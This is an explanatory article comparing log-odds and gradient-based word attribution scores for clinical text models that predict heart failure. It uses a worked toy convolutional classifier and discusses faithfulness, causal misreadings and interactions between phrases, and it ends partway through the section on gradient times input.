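# Showing clinicians which words drive a text model's prediction: log-odds scores and gradient saliency compared

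## What a word highlight is meant to tell a clinician

Hospital staff record much of what they know about a patient as free text, such as progress notes, discharge summaries and referral letters. Researchers train neural networks on these notes to estimate the chance that a patient will develop a disease, return to hospital or die. The output is a single number, which doesn't show a doctor where it came from. Word highlights are one attempt to explain it. Software gives each word in the notes an attribution score, a number for how much the word mattered to that prediction, and colours the word according to its score.

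Liu, Zhang and Razavian (2018) built such a system at New York University, described in *Deep EHR* (electronic health record). Their networks use twelve months of a patient's notes to estimate the probability of a first diagnosis of heart failure during a later six-month window. A three-month gap separates the notes from the window, so the prediction cannot rest on text that doctors wrote just before the diagnosis. The screen shows words that raised the estimated risk in red and words that lowered it in blue, with darker shades for larger effects.

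Mesinovic, Watkinson and Zhu (2023), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Risk Prediction*, distinguish risk prediction from diagnosis, where the model helps to detect a disease that is usually already present. This difference matters for highlights because a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can often order a test, while one who doubts a forecast can only wait or look at what the forecast is based on. Doctors also have to justify their decisions to colleagues and patients, as Mesinovic and colleagues point out, and a predicted risk of 23% is a poor justification on its own.

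A highlight's colour can be set by a score based on log-odds, a rescaled form of the predicted probability, or by one based on gradients, which measure how sharply the model's output responds to small changes in the input. Liu and colleagues tried both and judged the log-odds highlights more intuitive and the gradient highlights too noisy.

### From a page of notes to a probability

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are mostly whole words but can be parts of words or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents it inside the model. In *Deep EHR*, each embedding has 300 numbers, and words related to the same symptom have similar embeddings.

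The embeddings go into a classifier, a function that sorts inputs into classes. Here there are two classes, patients who will get the diagnosis and patients who will not. The classifier first produces a number that can take any value, positive or negative. This is the log-odds, or logit:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability of the diagnosis. Going the other way, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)). Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50, and negative values to anything below that. Equal steps in log-odds are not equal steps in probability: going from −3 to −2 takes the probability from 0.05 to 0.12, while going from 0 to 1 takes it from 0.50 to 0.73. The last step of the networks discussed here is a sum on the log-odds scale, which is why that scale is the natural place to ask how much a phrase added.

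The steps between the embeddings and the log-odds depend on the architecture. They are easiest to follow in a convolutional network, which contains filters, each a set of weights that spans a fixed number of neighbouring words, say two. The filter slides along the text, and at every position the network multiplies the filter's weights by the embeddings under it and adds up the products to get the filter's activation. A filter that training has tuned to "atrial fibrillation" (an irregular heart rhythm) has a high activation at that phrase and low activations elsewhere. Max pooling then keeps only each filter's highest activation over the whole note. In the standard version, which *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification* (Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg, 2018) analysed, the network then sets negative values to zero, multiplies each remaining value by an output weight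 and adds up the results.

Max pooling keeps only the highest-scoring phrase for each filter. If a note has 3,000 words and the network has three filters, at most three phrases affect the prediction. The others have no influence, even if a doctor would find them alarming.

However, a pooled phrase does not necessarily affect the prediction. Every filter has a strongest response in every note, even when the note contains nothing the filter is tuned to, so some phrases get through only because nothing else scored higher. Jacovi and colleagues called these accidental. In a film-review classifier, they set a threshold for each filter and discarded the pooled values below it, roughly 44% of the total, and accuracy did not fall. A highlighter that coloured every pooled phrase would therefore colour many that made no difference.

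A recurrent network processes text one token at a time, updating an internal state at each step. The usual type is the LSTM (long short-term memory), which has gates that control what the state keeps and drops. By the end of a long note, the state mixes the effects of thousands of words, so it does not provide a short list of the phrases that drove the prediction.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, instead update the representation of every token with a weighted mix of the representations of the other tokens. These weights, called attention weights, are non-negative and sum to one, so they look like ready-made importance scores. *ClinicalBERT* (2019) uses a transformer to predict hospital readmission from notes, and presents plots of the attention weights as the explanation of its predictions. The model has 144 attention mechanisms, so someone has to choose which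 to plot.

Jain, Mohammadi and Wallace (2019), in *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks*, added a single attention layer to several simpler networks and trained them on hospital notes. Keeping the rest of each network fixed, they then searched for attention weights as different as possible from the original ones that would still give almost the same prediction, and in most cases they found some. For one intensive-care patient, the emphasis shifted to quite different words while the output only changed from 0.694 to 0.699. If such different weights give nearly the same prediction, seeing one set doesn't tell a doctor why the model made it. The study covered attention layers on top of other encoders, not full transformers, but it is reason enough to test attention weights before treating them as attribution scores.

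### Three ways to read a red word

Suppose the software colours "furosemide" red in the notes of a patient with no diagnosis of heart failure. Furosemide is a diuretic, a drug that clears excess fluid from the body, and *Deep EHR* lists it among the words its convolutional model learned to use for heart failure. A doctor could take the red to mean that the model used this word, that the word is medically relevant, or that furosemide causes heart failure, in which case she might wonder whether to stop it.

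A highlight is at best evidence that the model used the word in its calculation. The other two readings of a highlight require evidence from outside the model.

Models use some words that no cardiologist would highlight. Liu and colleagues found that "daughter" was a relatively strong predictor of heart failure. The word usually appeared when a daughter had brought the patient in, which they believed was associated with age and poor health. Highlighting "daughter" therefore correctly shows what the model uses, and it also makes some clinical sense. *CausaLM* (2020) gives a more troubling example, using an invented clinical note to show how a classifier could come to rely on a doctor's verbose writing style. Unlike "daughter", verbosity reflects the writer rather than the patient, so such a classifier could fail on a short note with the same clinical content.

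Conversely, a note may mention swollen ankles, which any doctor would want to know about, in a phrase that doesn't score highest on any filter and so doesn't affect the prediction. Highlighting that phrase would misrepresent what the model used.

The causal reading of a highlight is the dangerous one, because doctors act on causes. Prediction models pick up whatever accompanied the outcome in past records, and treatments accompany disease because doctors give them to sick people. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) collects medical examples. One is a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that includes blood pressure medication among its predictors. For a woman who smokes and takes the medication, the model gives a five-year risk of 11%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. Most likely, earlier episodes of high blood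 pressure, which the model does not include, led doctors to prescribe the drug and also raised the patients' risk, so the lower figure is no reason for her to stop taking it. A clinician who sees "furosemide" highlighted in red could make the same mistake and conclude that the drug is raising the patient's risk.

Blue words can mislead as well. Van Geloven and colleagues recount the case of a pneumonia model that assigned low risk to patients with asthma. The model was meant to identify patients who could safely stay at home, but those with asthma had done well because hospitals had treated them intensively. In another model, of death from covid-19 among more than 17 million adults in the United Kingdom, current smokers appeared to be at lower risk than non-smokers. The model also included respiratory diseases, which smoking can cause, so part of the harm of smoking was probably counted under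 those diseases. Its developers had warned against a causal reading, but policy-makers in France still came close to leaving smokers out of measures to shield vulnerable people.

None of these three models coloured any text, but van Geloven and colleagues expect variable-importance measures for machine learning to invite the same misreading, and published work supports this. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of scoring methods, report that applied papers have made statements of the form "feature i caused the prediction" or "feature i is more important for the underlying phenomenon". They argue that no standard attribution method supports such statements without strong extra assumptions about how the data arose. *Artificial intelligence in gangrenous cholecystitis*, a review of models that predict a severe gallbladder infection, corrects one such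 claim about low potassium or sodium, which scored highly in one model and was present in 87.7% of patients with the condition and 48.1% of the others. The review calls this a predictor in one fitted model, not a risk factor discovered by AI, because the severity of the illness, its treatment or the timing of the blood tests could each produce the same pattern.

Anyone can test directly whether the word "furosemide" raises the model's output by deleting it from the note, running the model again and seeing whether the output falls. This test doesn't show what would happen if the patient stopped taking furosemide.

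### Faithfulness and plausibility

A word highlight can be scored on faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what the model used, and on plausibility, which is how well it matches what a human expert would point to. The natural language processing (NLP) paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues for keeping the two separate. It defines plausibility slightly more broadly, as how convincing an explanation is to humans. Researchers often measure plausibility by the highlight's overlap with words that human annotators have marked, which *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes as a proxy.

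Jacovi and Goldberg worried about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached it. In a clinic, the equivalent would be a model that relies on the length of the note while the highlighter marks "coronary" and "hypertension". A cardiologist would find those words reasonable and trust a prediction she should have rejected.

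Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness. People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Even if people make better decisions with the highlights on, that does not prove the highlights are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and would do better at their task, although the highlights reflect nothing about how the model reached its answer. Sun therefore treats utility, whether an explanation helps its user to reach a goal, as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

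Sun compared three forms of highlight. The form that links pairs of phrases did best on most measures, but it showed a trade-off between one standard measure of faithfulness and agreement with human annotators. Jacovi and Goldberg expected that no method would ever be perfectly faithful, since any explanation simplifies the model. They called for grading how faithful a method is, by task or by type of input, instead of classing it as faithful or not.

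In the 2018 judgement, "intuitive" refers to how plausible the highlights look. "Noisy" is harder to interpret. A scatter of odd words in red may come from a poor score, or it may accurately reflect a model that relies on odd words, and a reader can't tell which from the page alone.

### A toy classifier

A real network has too many numbers to follow by hand, so the calculations in later sections use a very small one. It is a convolutional classifier for heart failure with three filters, max pooling and no further layers between the pooled values and the output. In one patient's note the three filters respond most strongly to these phrases:

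| Phrase | Activation after pooling | Output weight |
|---|---|---|
| "atrial fibrillation" | 2.0 | +0.9 |
| "furosemide" | 1.5 | +0.8 |
| "regular exercise" | 1.0 | −0.7 |

A filter raises the estimated risk if its output weight is positive and lowers it if the weight is negative. The classifier multiplies each of the three activations by its output weight, sums the products and adds a bias of −3.5, which is the same for every patient. For this patient, the resulting log-odds are −1.2, which is a probability of 0.23.

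## Calculating a word's contribution in log-odds

Researchers use the term "log-odds" for at least four word scores. One comes from counting words in a collection of documents. The other three come from a trained neural network classifier: the amount a phrase adds to the output, the output when the phrase is the only input, and the fall in the output when the phrase is removed. In the toy classifier for heart failure, these three scores are equal. A second mention of the same disease in the note, or one extra layer in the network, is enough to make them differ, and a highlighter would colour different words depending on which score it used.

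### Counting words across documents

The corpus log-odds ratio measures how much more common a word is in one class of documents than in another. Suppose a word appears in 300 of 1,000 notes from patients who later developed heart failure (positive notes) and in 60 of 1,000 notes from patients who did not (negative notes). The odds of finding the word are 300/700 = 0.43 in the positive notes and 60/940 = 0.064 in the negative ones. Their ratio is 6.7, and its natural logarithm is 1.90. Taking the logarithm makes the score symmetric around zero, so swapping the two groups gives −1.90.

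Rare words cause trouble here, because a word that appears in only one group has an infinite ratio. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, met this problem when they compared what Democrats and Republicans said about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. When they kept the infinite values, the most Democratic word was a form of "bankruptcy", which had come up because of an amendment to a bankruptcy bill. A common remedy is to add a small constant α to every count:

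δ = ln[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − ln[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

Here y is the number of times a group uses the word, n is the total number of words the group uses, and α₀ is the sum of α over the vocabulary. Monroe and colleagues counted uses of a word. If we count notes instead, y is the number of the group's notes that contain the word, n is the group's total number of notes, and α₀ is 2α, because a note either contains the word or does not.

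Smoothing removes the infinities, but rare words still rank near the top. With α = 0.5, a word found in three positive notes and no negative ones scores 1.95, slightly more than the word found in 360 notes. Monroe and colleagues therefore divided each score by its standard error, which is roughly the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four smoothed counts. This gives the common word a z-score of 12.7 and the rare one a z-score of 1.3, below the usual cut-off of 1.96. In the Senate speeches, the top-ranked words included ones about babies on the Republican side and ones about women and their rights on the Democratic side. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) uses the same measure to find the words that best separate two groups of texts.

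The figure of 1.90 summarizes 2,000 notes, so it is the same for every patient. A neural network trained on those notes might not use the word at all. Monroe and colleagues considered using classifiers for their own question but decided against it because a senator's party influences word choice, not the reverse. A tool that highlights words has to work in the opposite direction, from the words in one note to one prediction.

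In a simple classifier called naive Bayes, however, a word's corpus log-odds ratio equals its effect on the output. Naive Bayes assumes that words occur independently of one another within each class, so its log-odds are a sum with one term per word. The word in the example adds ln(0.30/0.06) = +1.61 when a note contains it and ln(0.70/0.94) = −0.29 when a note does not. Deleting the word from a note therefore lowers the output by 1.90, which is exactly the corpus log-odds ratio.

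*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) illustrates this kind of sum with a Titanic passenger, an adult woman in third class. Overall, 32% of passengers survived, but naive Bayes gives her a 67% chance. Her sex raises the estimate, while her class and age lower it. Štrumbelj and Kononenko consider this built-in explanation one of the main reasons medical researchers have used naive Bayes so often. Statisticians call a term such as ln(0.30/0.06) the weight of evidence. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) later used it as the basis of an explanation method for other classifiers.

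### Output weight times activation

A convolutional network with max pooling and a linear output layer also produces its log-odds as a sum:

log-odds = b + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₘpₘ

where pⱼ is the activation of filter j after pooling, wⱼ is its output weight and b is the bias. Each pⱼ comes from a single phrase in the note, so wⱼpⱼ is the amount which that phrase adds through filter j. If several filters pool the same phrase, their terms together make up the phrase's log-odds contribution. Some networks produce one output per class and turn these into probabilities with a softmax function. With two classes, the log-odds are the difference between the two outputs, and wⱼ is then the difference between the filter's two weights.

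The toy classifier gives these contributions:

| Phrase | Activation × weight | Contribution | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "atrial fibrillation" | 2.0 × 0.9 | +1.8 | multiplied by 6.0 |
| "furosemide" | 1.5 × 0.8 | +1.2 | multiplied by 3.3 |
| "regular exercise" | 1.0 × −0.7 | −0.7 | multiplied by 0.5 |

They sum to 2.3, which the bias brings down to the patient's log-odds of −1.2.

The same breakdown does not work for probabilities. If "atrial fibrillation" is added to the bias first, the probability rises from 0.03 to 0.15. If it is added last, after the other two phrases, the probability rises from 0.05 to 0.23. The phrase therefore adds 12 or 18 percentage points depending on the order, and the network gives no reason to prefer either order. In log-odds it adds 1.8 either way. However, doctors don't think in log-odds, and the multiplier of six applies to odds, not to the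 probability they see on the screen.

Craig, Arias and Gillman (2017), in *Predicting readmission risk from doctors' notes*, designed a network around this calculation. They trained it to predict unplanned readmission within 30 days, using discharge notes from a hospital in Sarasota, Florida, where they had data on 141,226 stays. They deliberately kept the network shallow. Its output layer acts directly on the pooled values, each of which comes from one three-word phrase, so the phrases that most influenced a prediction are easy to look up. The model's c-statistic, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted, was 0.70, compared with 0.66 for a logistic regression on length of stay, other illnesses and similar records. The gain is modest, but it shows that a network simple enough to give exact contributions still had some predictive value.

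Craig and colleagues defined a filter's contribution as its pooled value multiplied by its output weight, and recorded it for every note in the training data. They then examined the phrases that produced the most extreme values. One filter responded to doctors' statements of a poor prognosis, while others responded to heart surgery and biopsies, to steroids, or to diabetes. Highlighting a doctor's own prognosis may accurately show what the model used, but the doctor who wrote it learns nothing new.

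A contribution is measured relative to an activation of zero, which may be unrealistic because every filter pools something from every note. If the arrhythmia filter in the toy classifier typically reaches 0.5 on notes that don't mention arrhythmia, then 0.45 of the 1.8 is present for almost everyone and acts as part of the bias. Liu and colleagues suspected something similar in their networks, where they saw many weak negative predictors for each disease. They tried to remove these by forbidding negative weights in the output layer, but this didn't work. A gentler fix is to subtract each filter's average contribution over many notes and add those averages to the bias. The total stays the same, and the colours then show how this patient's note differs from other notes. Craig and colleagues took a step in this direction by studying the filters whose contributions varied most between patients,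 as well as those with the largest contributions.

Highlighting text can also omit part of what determines the log-odds. The networks in *Deep EHR* can take laboratory values and demographic data alongside the pooled phrases. A high creatinine level or an age of 85 may then change the log-odds more than any phrase does, without appearing in the highlights.

### From phrases to words

The contribution belongs to a whole phrase, so it has to be divided among the words before the screen can colour them. Jacovi and colleagues showed that a filter's activation splits exactly into one score per word, because the activation is a sum over the words in the phrase. In a classifier of product reviews, the phrase "is extremely useful" had an activation of 9.5, of which "is" supplied 2.3, "extremely" 3.24 and "useful" 3.96. Multiplying each word's score by the filter's output weight converts it to log-odds.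 If "atrial" supplies 0.6 of the toy filter's 2.0 and "fibrillation" supplies 1.4, they contribute +0.54 and +1.26 to the log-odds.

The split also shows how a filter handles negation. When "not" replaces "extremely" in the review phrase, the middle score becomes −3.4 and the activation drops to 2.86. After a drop that large, another phrase usually scores higher at the pooling step, so the negated phrase contributes zero and the screen leaves it uncoloured. The word "not" affected the calculation by keeping the phrase out, but a display of contributions can't show that. A doctor who sees "no atrial fibrillation" uncoloured can't tell whether the model accounted for the denial or missed the phrase.

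### Scoring a phrase on its own

The breakdown so far requires a linear output layer. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) notes that the original text network of this type had a single linear layer after pooling, but that designers can add hidden layers to make it more powerful. Liu and colleagues did so because a hidden layer can learn interactions between phrases. Jacovi and colleagues pointed out that non-linear layers after pooling make it much harder to determine how each filter contributes to each class.

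One of the models in *Deep EHR* is deeper still. It runs a convolutional network over the notes from each hospital visit and passes the results to an LSTM, which reads the visits in order. No single weight connects a pooled phrase to the output, so Liu and colleagues replaced the contribution with an isolated-phrase score:

isolated-phrase score = f(phrase alone) − f(empty input)

where f is the model's log-odds. The empty input consists of padding, the filler tokens that bring all notes to the same length. In the toy classifier, assuming that padding activates no filter, the empty input gives −3.5 and "atrial fibrillation" alone gives −1.7. The difference is +1.8, the same as the contribution. Without the subtraction, the phrase would get −1.7 and the software would colour it blue, as if it lowered the risk.

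A word usually falls inside several phrases, each with its own score. Liu and colleagues gave the word the score of the longest phrase, and if several phrases were equally long, the score with the largest absolute value. Suppose "atrial fibrillation" scores +1.8, "new atrial fibrillation" scores +1.5 and "atrial fibrillation resolved" scores −0.4. "Fibrillation" then gets +1.5, because the three-word phrases take priority over the two-word phrase and 1.5 is further from zero than −0.4. "New" and "atrial" get +1.5 too. Liu and colleagues chose the rule for simplicity, and it keeps the display tidy, but the word scores no longer sum to the prediction because adding them up counts the same 1.5 three times.

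The input is a more serious worry. Their visit-based model takes up to 30 visits of 800 tokens each, or 24,000 positions. When it scores one phrase, at most five real words fill those positions and the rest is padding. Every patient in the training data had notes from at least two visits, so the model was never trained on such an input. Its output may therefore be a poor guide to the phrase's effect in a full record.

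### Deleting a phrase from the note

The deletion score avoids near-empty inputs by starting from the complete note:

deletion score = f(note) − f(note without the phrase)

A positive score means the phrase raised the estimated risk. If nothing else in the note activates the filter, removing "atrial fibrillation" from the toy note lowers the log-odds from −1.2 to −3.0, a deletion score of +1.8. The calculation doesn't require access to the network's internals, so it works with any classifier. However, it requires an extra run of the model for each word or phrase, whereas the original run already provides the contributions.

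The idea predates its use on text. In 2008, Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed a general method of this kind for classifiers whose inputs are a fixed set of features. As Štrumbelj and Kononenko describe it, the method compares the model's prediction with its average prediction when one feature varies and the rest stay the same. The average represents the prediction when that feature's value is unknown. The method can be simpler for a text classifier, because one can remove the word.

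Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with recurrent networks that classified film reviews. Their score is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, which differs from a fall in log-odds in two respects. It requires the correct label, and a hospital does not yet have one for a patient whose future it wants to predict. It also divides the change by the original value, so words in confident predictions get enormous scores. For example, a word whose removal lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.99 to 0.65 scores about 42, while one that lowers it from 0.60 to 0.03 scores about 6. In log-odds, both words are worth about 4. This may partly explain why "masterpiece" scored 104 in one of their networks and 3.3 in another. (The printed formula also has the opposite sign to the scores in the tables,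 where a positive number marks a helpful word.)

The negative scores are the most useful part of the study because they mark words whose removal brings the model closer to the right answer. Examples include "bonehead" in a review that praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" and "skip" in a review that advised readers to skip work to see the film. In both cases the model had relied on the word's usual meaning instead of its meaning in context. A hospital could run the same check on the records of past patients, whose outcomes it knows, to find words that regularly push a classifier toward the wrong answer. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. This search can identify words that matter only in combination.

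### Repeated findings and combined findings

Clinical notes repeat information, which makes the deletion score differ from the other two. Suppose the toy patient's note mentions the arrhythmia a second time, in slightly different words that activate the same filter at 1.6. Max pooling still keeps 2.0, so the prediction does not change. Deleting the first mention then lowers the pooled value to 1.6 and reduces the log-odds by 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36.

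| | Contribution | Isolated-phrase score | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First mention (activation 2.0) | +1.80 | +1.80 | +0.36 |
| Second mention (activation 1.6) | 0 | +1.44 | 0 |

These numbers are all correct. The network got 1.8 from the first mention, and without that mention it would have got 1.44 from the second. However, the deletion scores would mislead a doctor who took them to measure the importance of the arrhythmia. If the two mentions were identical, both would have a deletion score of zero, and the best-documented problem in the record would have no colour. In the toy example, deleting all mentions of the finding at once solves this, because the log-odds then fall by the full 1.8. To do this in a real note, the software would have to recognise "AF", "a-fib" and "irregular rhythm" as the same finding.

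Štrumbelj and Kononenko made the same objection to the 2008 method with an example from logic. The expression "1 OR 1" is still certain to be true if either value is hidden, so a method that hides one value at a time assigns no importance to either.

Combinations of findings cause the opposite problem. Suppose a hidden unit computes relu(a + b − 1), where relu replaces negative numbers with zero, and a and b are the activations of two phrases, each 1 if the phrase is in the note and 0 if not. The unit's output is added to the log-odds with a weight of 1. The output is 1 when both phrases are present and relu(0) = 0 when only one is, so each phrase has an isolated-phrase score of 0. Deleting either phrase removes the whole effect, so each has a deletion score of 1. The isolated-phrase scores sum to 0 and the deletion scores to 2, although the true effect of the pair is 1. Separate scores for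 the two phrases cannot describe this effect exactly, because neither phrase adds anything without the other.

This matters for the comparison in *Deep EHR*, whose visit-based model has a hidden layer of 256 units just before the output. Layers like this are meant to pick up combinations of features. If the model has learned that swollen ankles and breathlessness matter mainly as a pair, scoring each phrase in isolation will hide that. Liu and colleagues seem to have been aware of this limitation. They listed masking individual features as future work because it would better account for interactions. Their highlights may have looked intuitive partly because the method left out the effects of combinations.

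Štrumbelj and Kononenko's own solution was the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. It adds the phrases to an empty input one at a time, notes how much the output changes when each phrase arrives, and averages that change over every possible order. The resulting scores always sum to the difference between the full prediction and the prediction with no information. The table applies it to three ways of combining two phrases, with a = b = 1 as before:

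| How the network combines the phrases | Joint effect | Isolated-phrase score of each | Deletion score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them: a + b | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Needs both: relu(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Needs only one: 1 − relu(1 − a − b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

Shapley values add up to the correct total in every row, but they give the same 0.5 whether the network needs both phrases or either is enough. If a doctor learns that one of the two findings was an error, the effect disappears in the first case, but the prediction stands in the second. The doctor can distinguish the cases if the software calculates both the isolated-phrase and deletion scores. A deletion score well above the isolated-phrase score suggests that the phrase depends on something else in the note, while one well below it suggests that something else can take the phrase's place.

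Exact Shapley values also take a lot of computation, because the number of subsets doubles with each added phrase. Twenty phrases have more than a million subsets, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the values from a random sample of orderings. SHAP, a widely used method for scoring words, is also based on Shapley values.

### Networks without pooled phrases

The contribution formula works only if each pooled value can be traced to a phrase, and many architectures do not allow that. Liu and colleagues' most accurate model is an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and then applies max pooling to its internal states. Without a hidden layer after pooling, its log-odds would still be an exact sum of pooled values, each from a known position in the text. But the state at that position also reflects words before and after it, possibly far away, so crediting the value to the word at that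 position would be a guess.

Transformers have no pooling step of this kind. The last layer of a transformer classifier is usually linear too, but it acts on a vector that mixes information from the whole text, so the layer's terms do not belong to particular phrases. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (2024) proves that one-layer transformers cannot represent any model that gives each word a score and adds up the scores, except trivial ones whose output is constant or depends only on the first token.

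An additive model cannot match attention, because attention takes a weighted average. Ignoring word position, if a text consists of one repeated word, that average is the same for four repetitions as for three. An additive model that gives the word a non-zero score would change its output with each repetition.

The isolated-phrase score and the deletion score only require the model's inputs and outputs, so they can also be computed for transformers, but averaging changes what they measure. A simplified model might give ten words equal attention and output the average of their values. If "fibrillation" has a value of 3 and the other nine words have a value of 0, the output is 0.3, and deleting "fibrillation" lowers it by 0.3. On its own, the word produces an output of 3, ten times as much, because it isn't averaged with the other words. Deleting one of the nine neutral words raises the output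 from 0.30 to 0.33, so that word gets a slightly negative score even though it carries no information about the heart.

Real transformers learn to give some words far more attention than others, which can make this dilution much weaker. They also stack many layers, which makes the dilution hard to predict. Deletion is the safer of the two scores for a transformer because it changes the note as little as possible. It still handles repeated findings poorly, because a transformer, like a convolutional network, can detect the same diagnosis from another sentence.

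## Calculating a word's score from gradients

Gradients give every word in the note a score after one forward and one backward pass through the network, whereas deletion takes a separate run of the model for each word. Gradients also work for networks whose output does not split into contributions from phrases.

The gradient of the log-odds with respect to a word's embedding is a vector of the same length as the embedding, so a 300-number embedding has a 300-number gradient. Each number in the gradient is the rate at which the log-odds change as the matching number in the embedding increases and everything else in the note stays the same. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule at every layer, from the output back to the input. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed.

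To colour a word by its gradient, a developer has to choose which output to differentiate and how to combine the word's 300 gradient values into one score. The methods differ mostly in how they combine the values.

### The length of the gradient

In the toy classifier, the gradients are easy to find by hand. The activation of the arrhythmia filter is a sum with one term per word:

activation = u₁·e₁ + u₂·e₂

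where e₁ and e₂ are the embeddings of "atrial" and "fibrillation", u₁ and u₂ are the parts of the filter that face them, and the dot stands for the dot product. The output weight is 0.9, so the gradient of the log-odds is 0.9u₁ for "atrial" and 0.9u₂ for "fibrillation". Words outside the three pooled phrases have a gradient of zero, because a tiny change to their embeddings does not change which phrases win the pooling.

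Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients in this way to explain image classifiers. They started from a linear model, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the gradient supplies that function's weights. Each pixel has three colour channels, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three absolute values. Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, carried the idea over to word embeddings. They plotted the absolute value for every dimension of every word, which gives a grid, not a single score. Liu and colleagues used the gradient norm, which does give a single score:

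gradient norm = ‖g‖ = √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

where g is the word's gradient and d is the number of dimensions. In the toy classifier, this is the length of the filter part multiplied by the size of the output weight:

| Word | Length of filter part | Size of output weight | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "regular" | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.05 |
| "exercise" | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.98 |
| "furosemide" | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.96 |
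| "fibrillation" | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| "atrial" | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 |

The two words that lower this patient's risk get the highest scores. The scores are gradient lengths, which are never negative, so they don't show whether a word raises or lowers the risk. A doctor who saw "regular exercise" in the darkest shade would probably take it for the main warning sign.

A less obvious problem is that the words' embeddings do not appear in the table, so whatever word comes second in the phrase that the arrhythmia filter pools gets a score of 0.90. Suppose another patient's note never mentions an arrhythmia, and the filter pools "left ankle" with an activation of 0.1. That phrase adds only 0.09 to the log-odds, but "ankle" gets the same 0.90 as "fibrillation" did. The convolutional model in *Deep EHR* has hundreds of filters, and any of them can pool an irrelevant phrase like this, so a display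 of gradient norms could colour many irrelevant words at full strength. This is probably part of what Liu and colleagues saw as noise.

Liu and colleagues also divided each word's gradient norm by the number of times the word occurred, because padding otherwise scored highly just by being repeated. This suggests that they calculated one gradient per vocabulary word, summed over all its positions. If "fibrillation" occurs four times in a note and the filter pools only one occurrence, the division cuts the word's score from 0.90 to 0.23, although the prediction has not changed. They did not correct their log-odds scores this way.

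The gradient norm measures how sensitive the log-odds are to small changes in a word's embedding. Moving the embedding of "regular" by 0.01 in the most effective direction changes the log-odds by 0.0105. This is a sensible measure for images, since slightly altering a pixel gives another valid image. In text, there is usually no word 0.01 away from "regular", so the norm describes the model's response to inputs that no doctor could write.

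### Log-odds, probability or loss

The calculation so far differentiated the log-odds. Differentiating the probability gives, by the chain rule:

∂p/∂e = p(1 − p) × ∂f/∂e

where f is the log-odds. For the toy patient, p(1 − p) is 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.18, so the score for "fibrillation" drops from 0.90 to 0.16 and every other score shrinks in the same proportion. The ranking within the note stays the same.

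These scores cannot be compared between notes because the factor p(1 − p) varies with the predicted risk. It is 0.25 at a risk of 50% and 0.01 at 99%. If "fibrillation" plays the same part in both predictions, it scores 0.23 for the first patient and 0.01 for the second. On a fixed colour scale, the higher-risk patient's notes would look almost blank. Rescaling the colours within each note hides this problem, but the same dark red can then represent different scores for different patients.

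*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) advised calculating scores from the value just before the final sigmoid, the function that turns log-odds into a probability, because redundant evidence can lower scores calculated from the probability. In the paper's example, one very strong input scores 0.5 on the probability scale when it is alone, but only 0.25 when a second, equally strong input is present. Measured before the sigmoid, each input scores 100 in both cases.

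One can also differentiate the loss, the measure of error that training minimizes. Li, Chen and colleagues defined their score using the model's class score but described their plots as derivatives of the loss. A hospital cannot use the loss for a forecast because it depends on the correct label, which is not yet known. *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018), which draws saliency maps for a convolutional classifier of film reviews, specifies the derivative of the prediction instead. Liu and colleagues also differentiated "the prediction", which would normally be the probability in a network that ends in a sigmoid.

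### Gradient times input

A small change to the calculation brings the word itself back in. Instead of taking the gradient's length, the software takes its dot product with the word's embedding:

gradient times input = g · e

In the toy classifier, the gradient for "atrial" is 0.9u₁, so its score is 0.9 × (u₁·e₁). The quantity u₁·e₁ is what "atrial" supplies to the filter's activation, namely 0.6, which gives a score of +0.54. If "regular" supplies 0.4 of its filter's activation and "exercise" supplies 0.6, the full set of scores is:

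| Phrase | Gradient times input, by word | Sum for the phrase | Log-odds contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "atrial fibrillation" | +0.54, +1.26 | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| "furosemide" | +1.20 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| "regular exercise" | −0.28, −0.42 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

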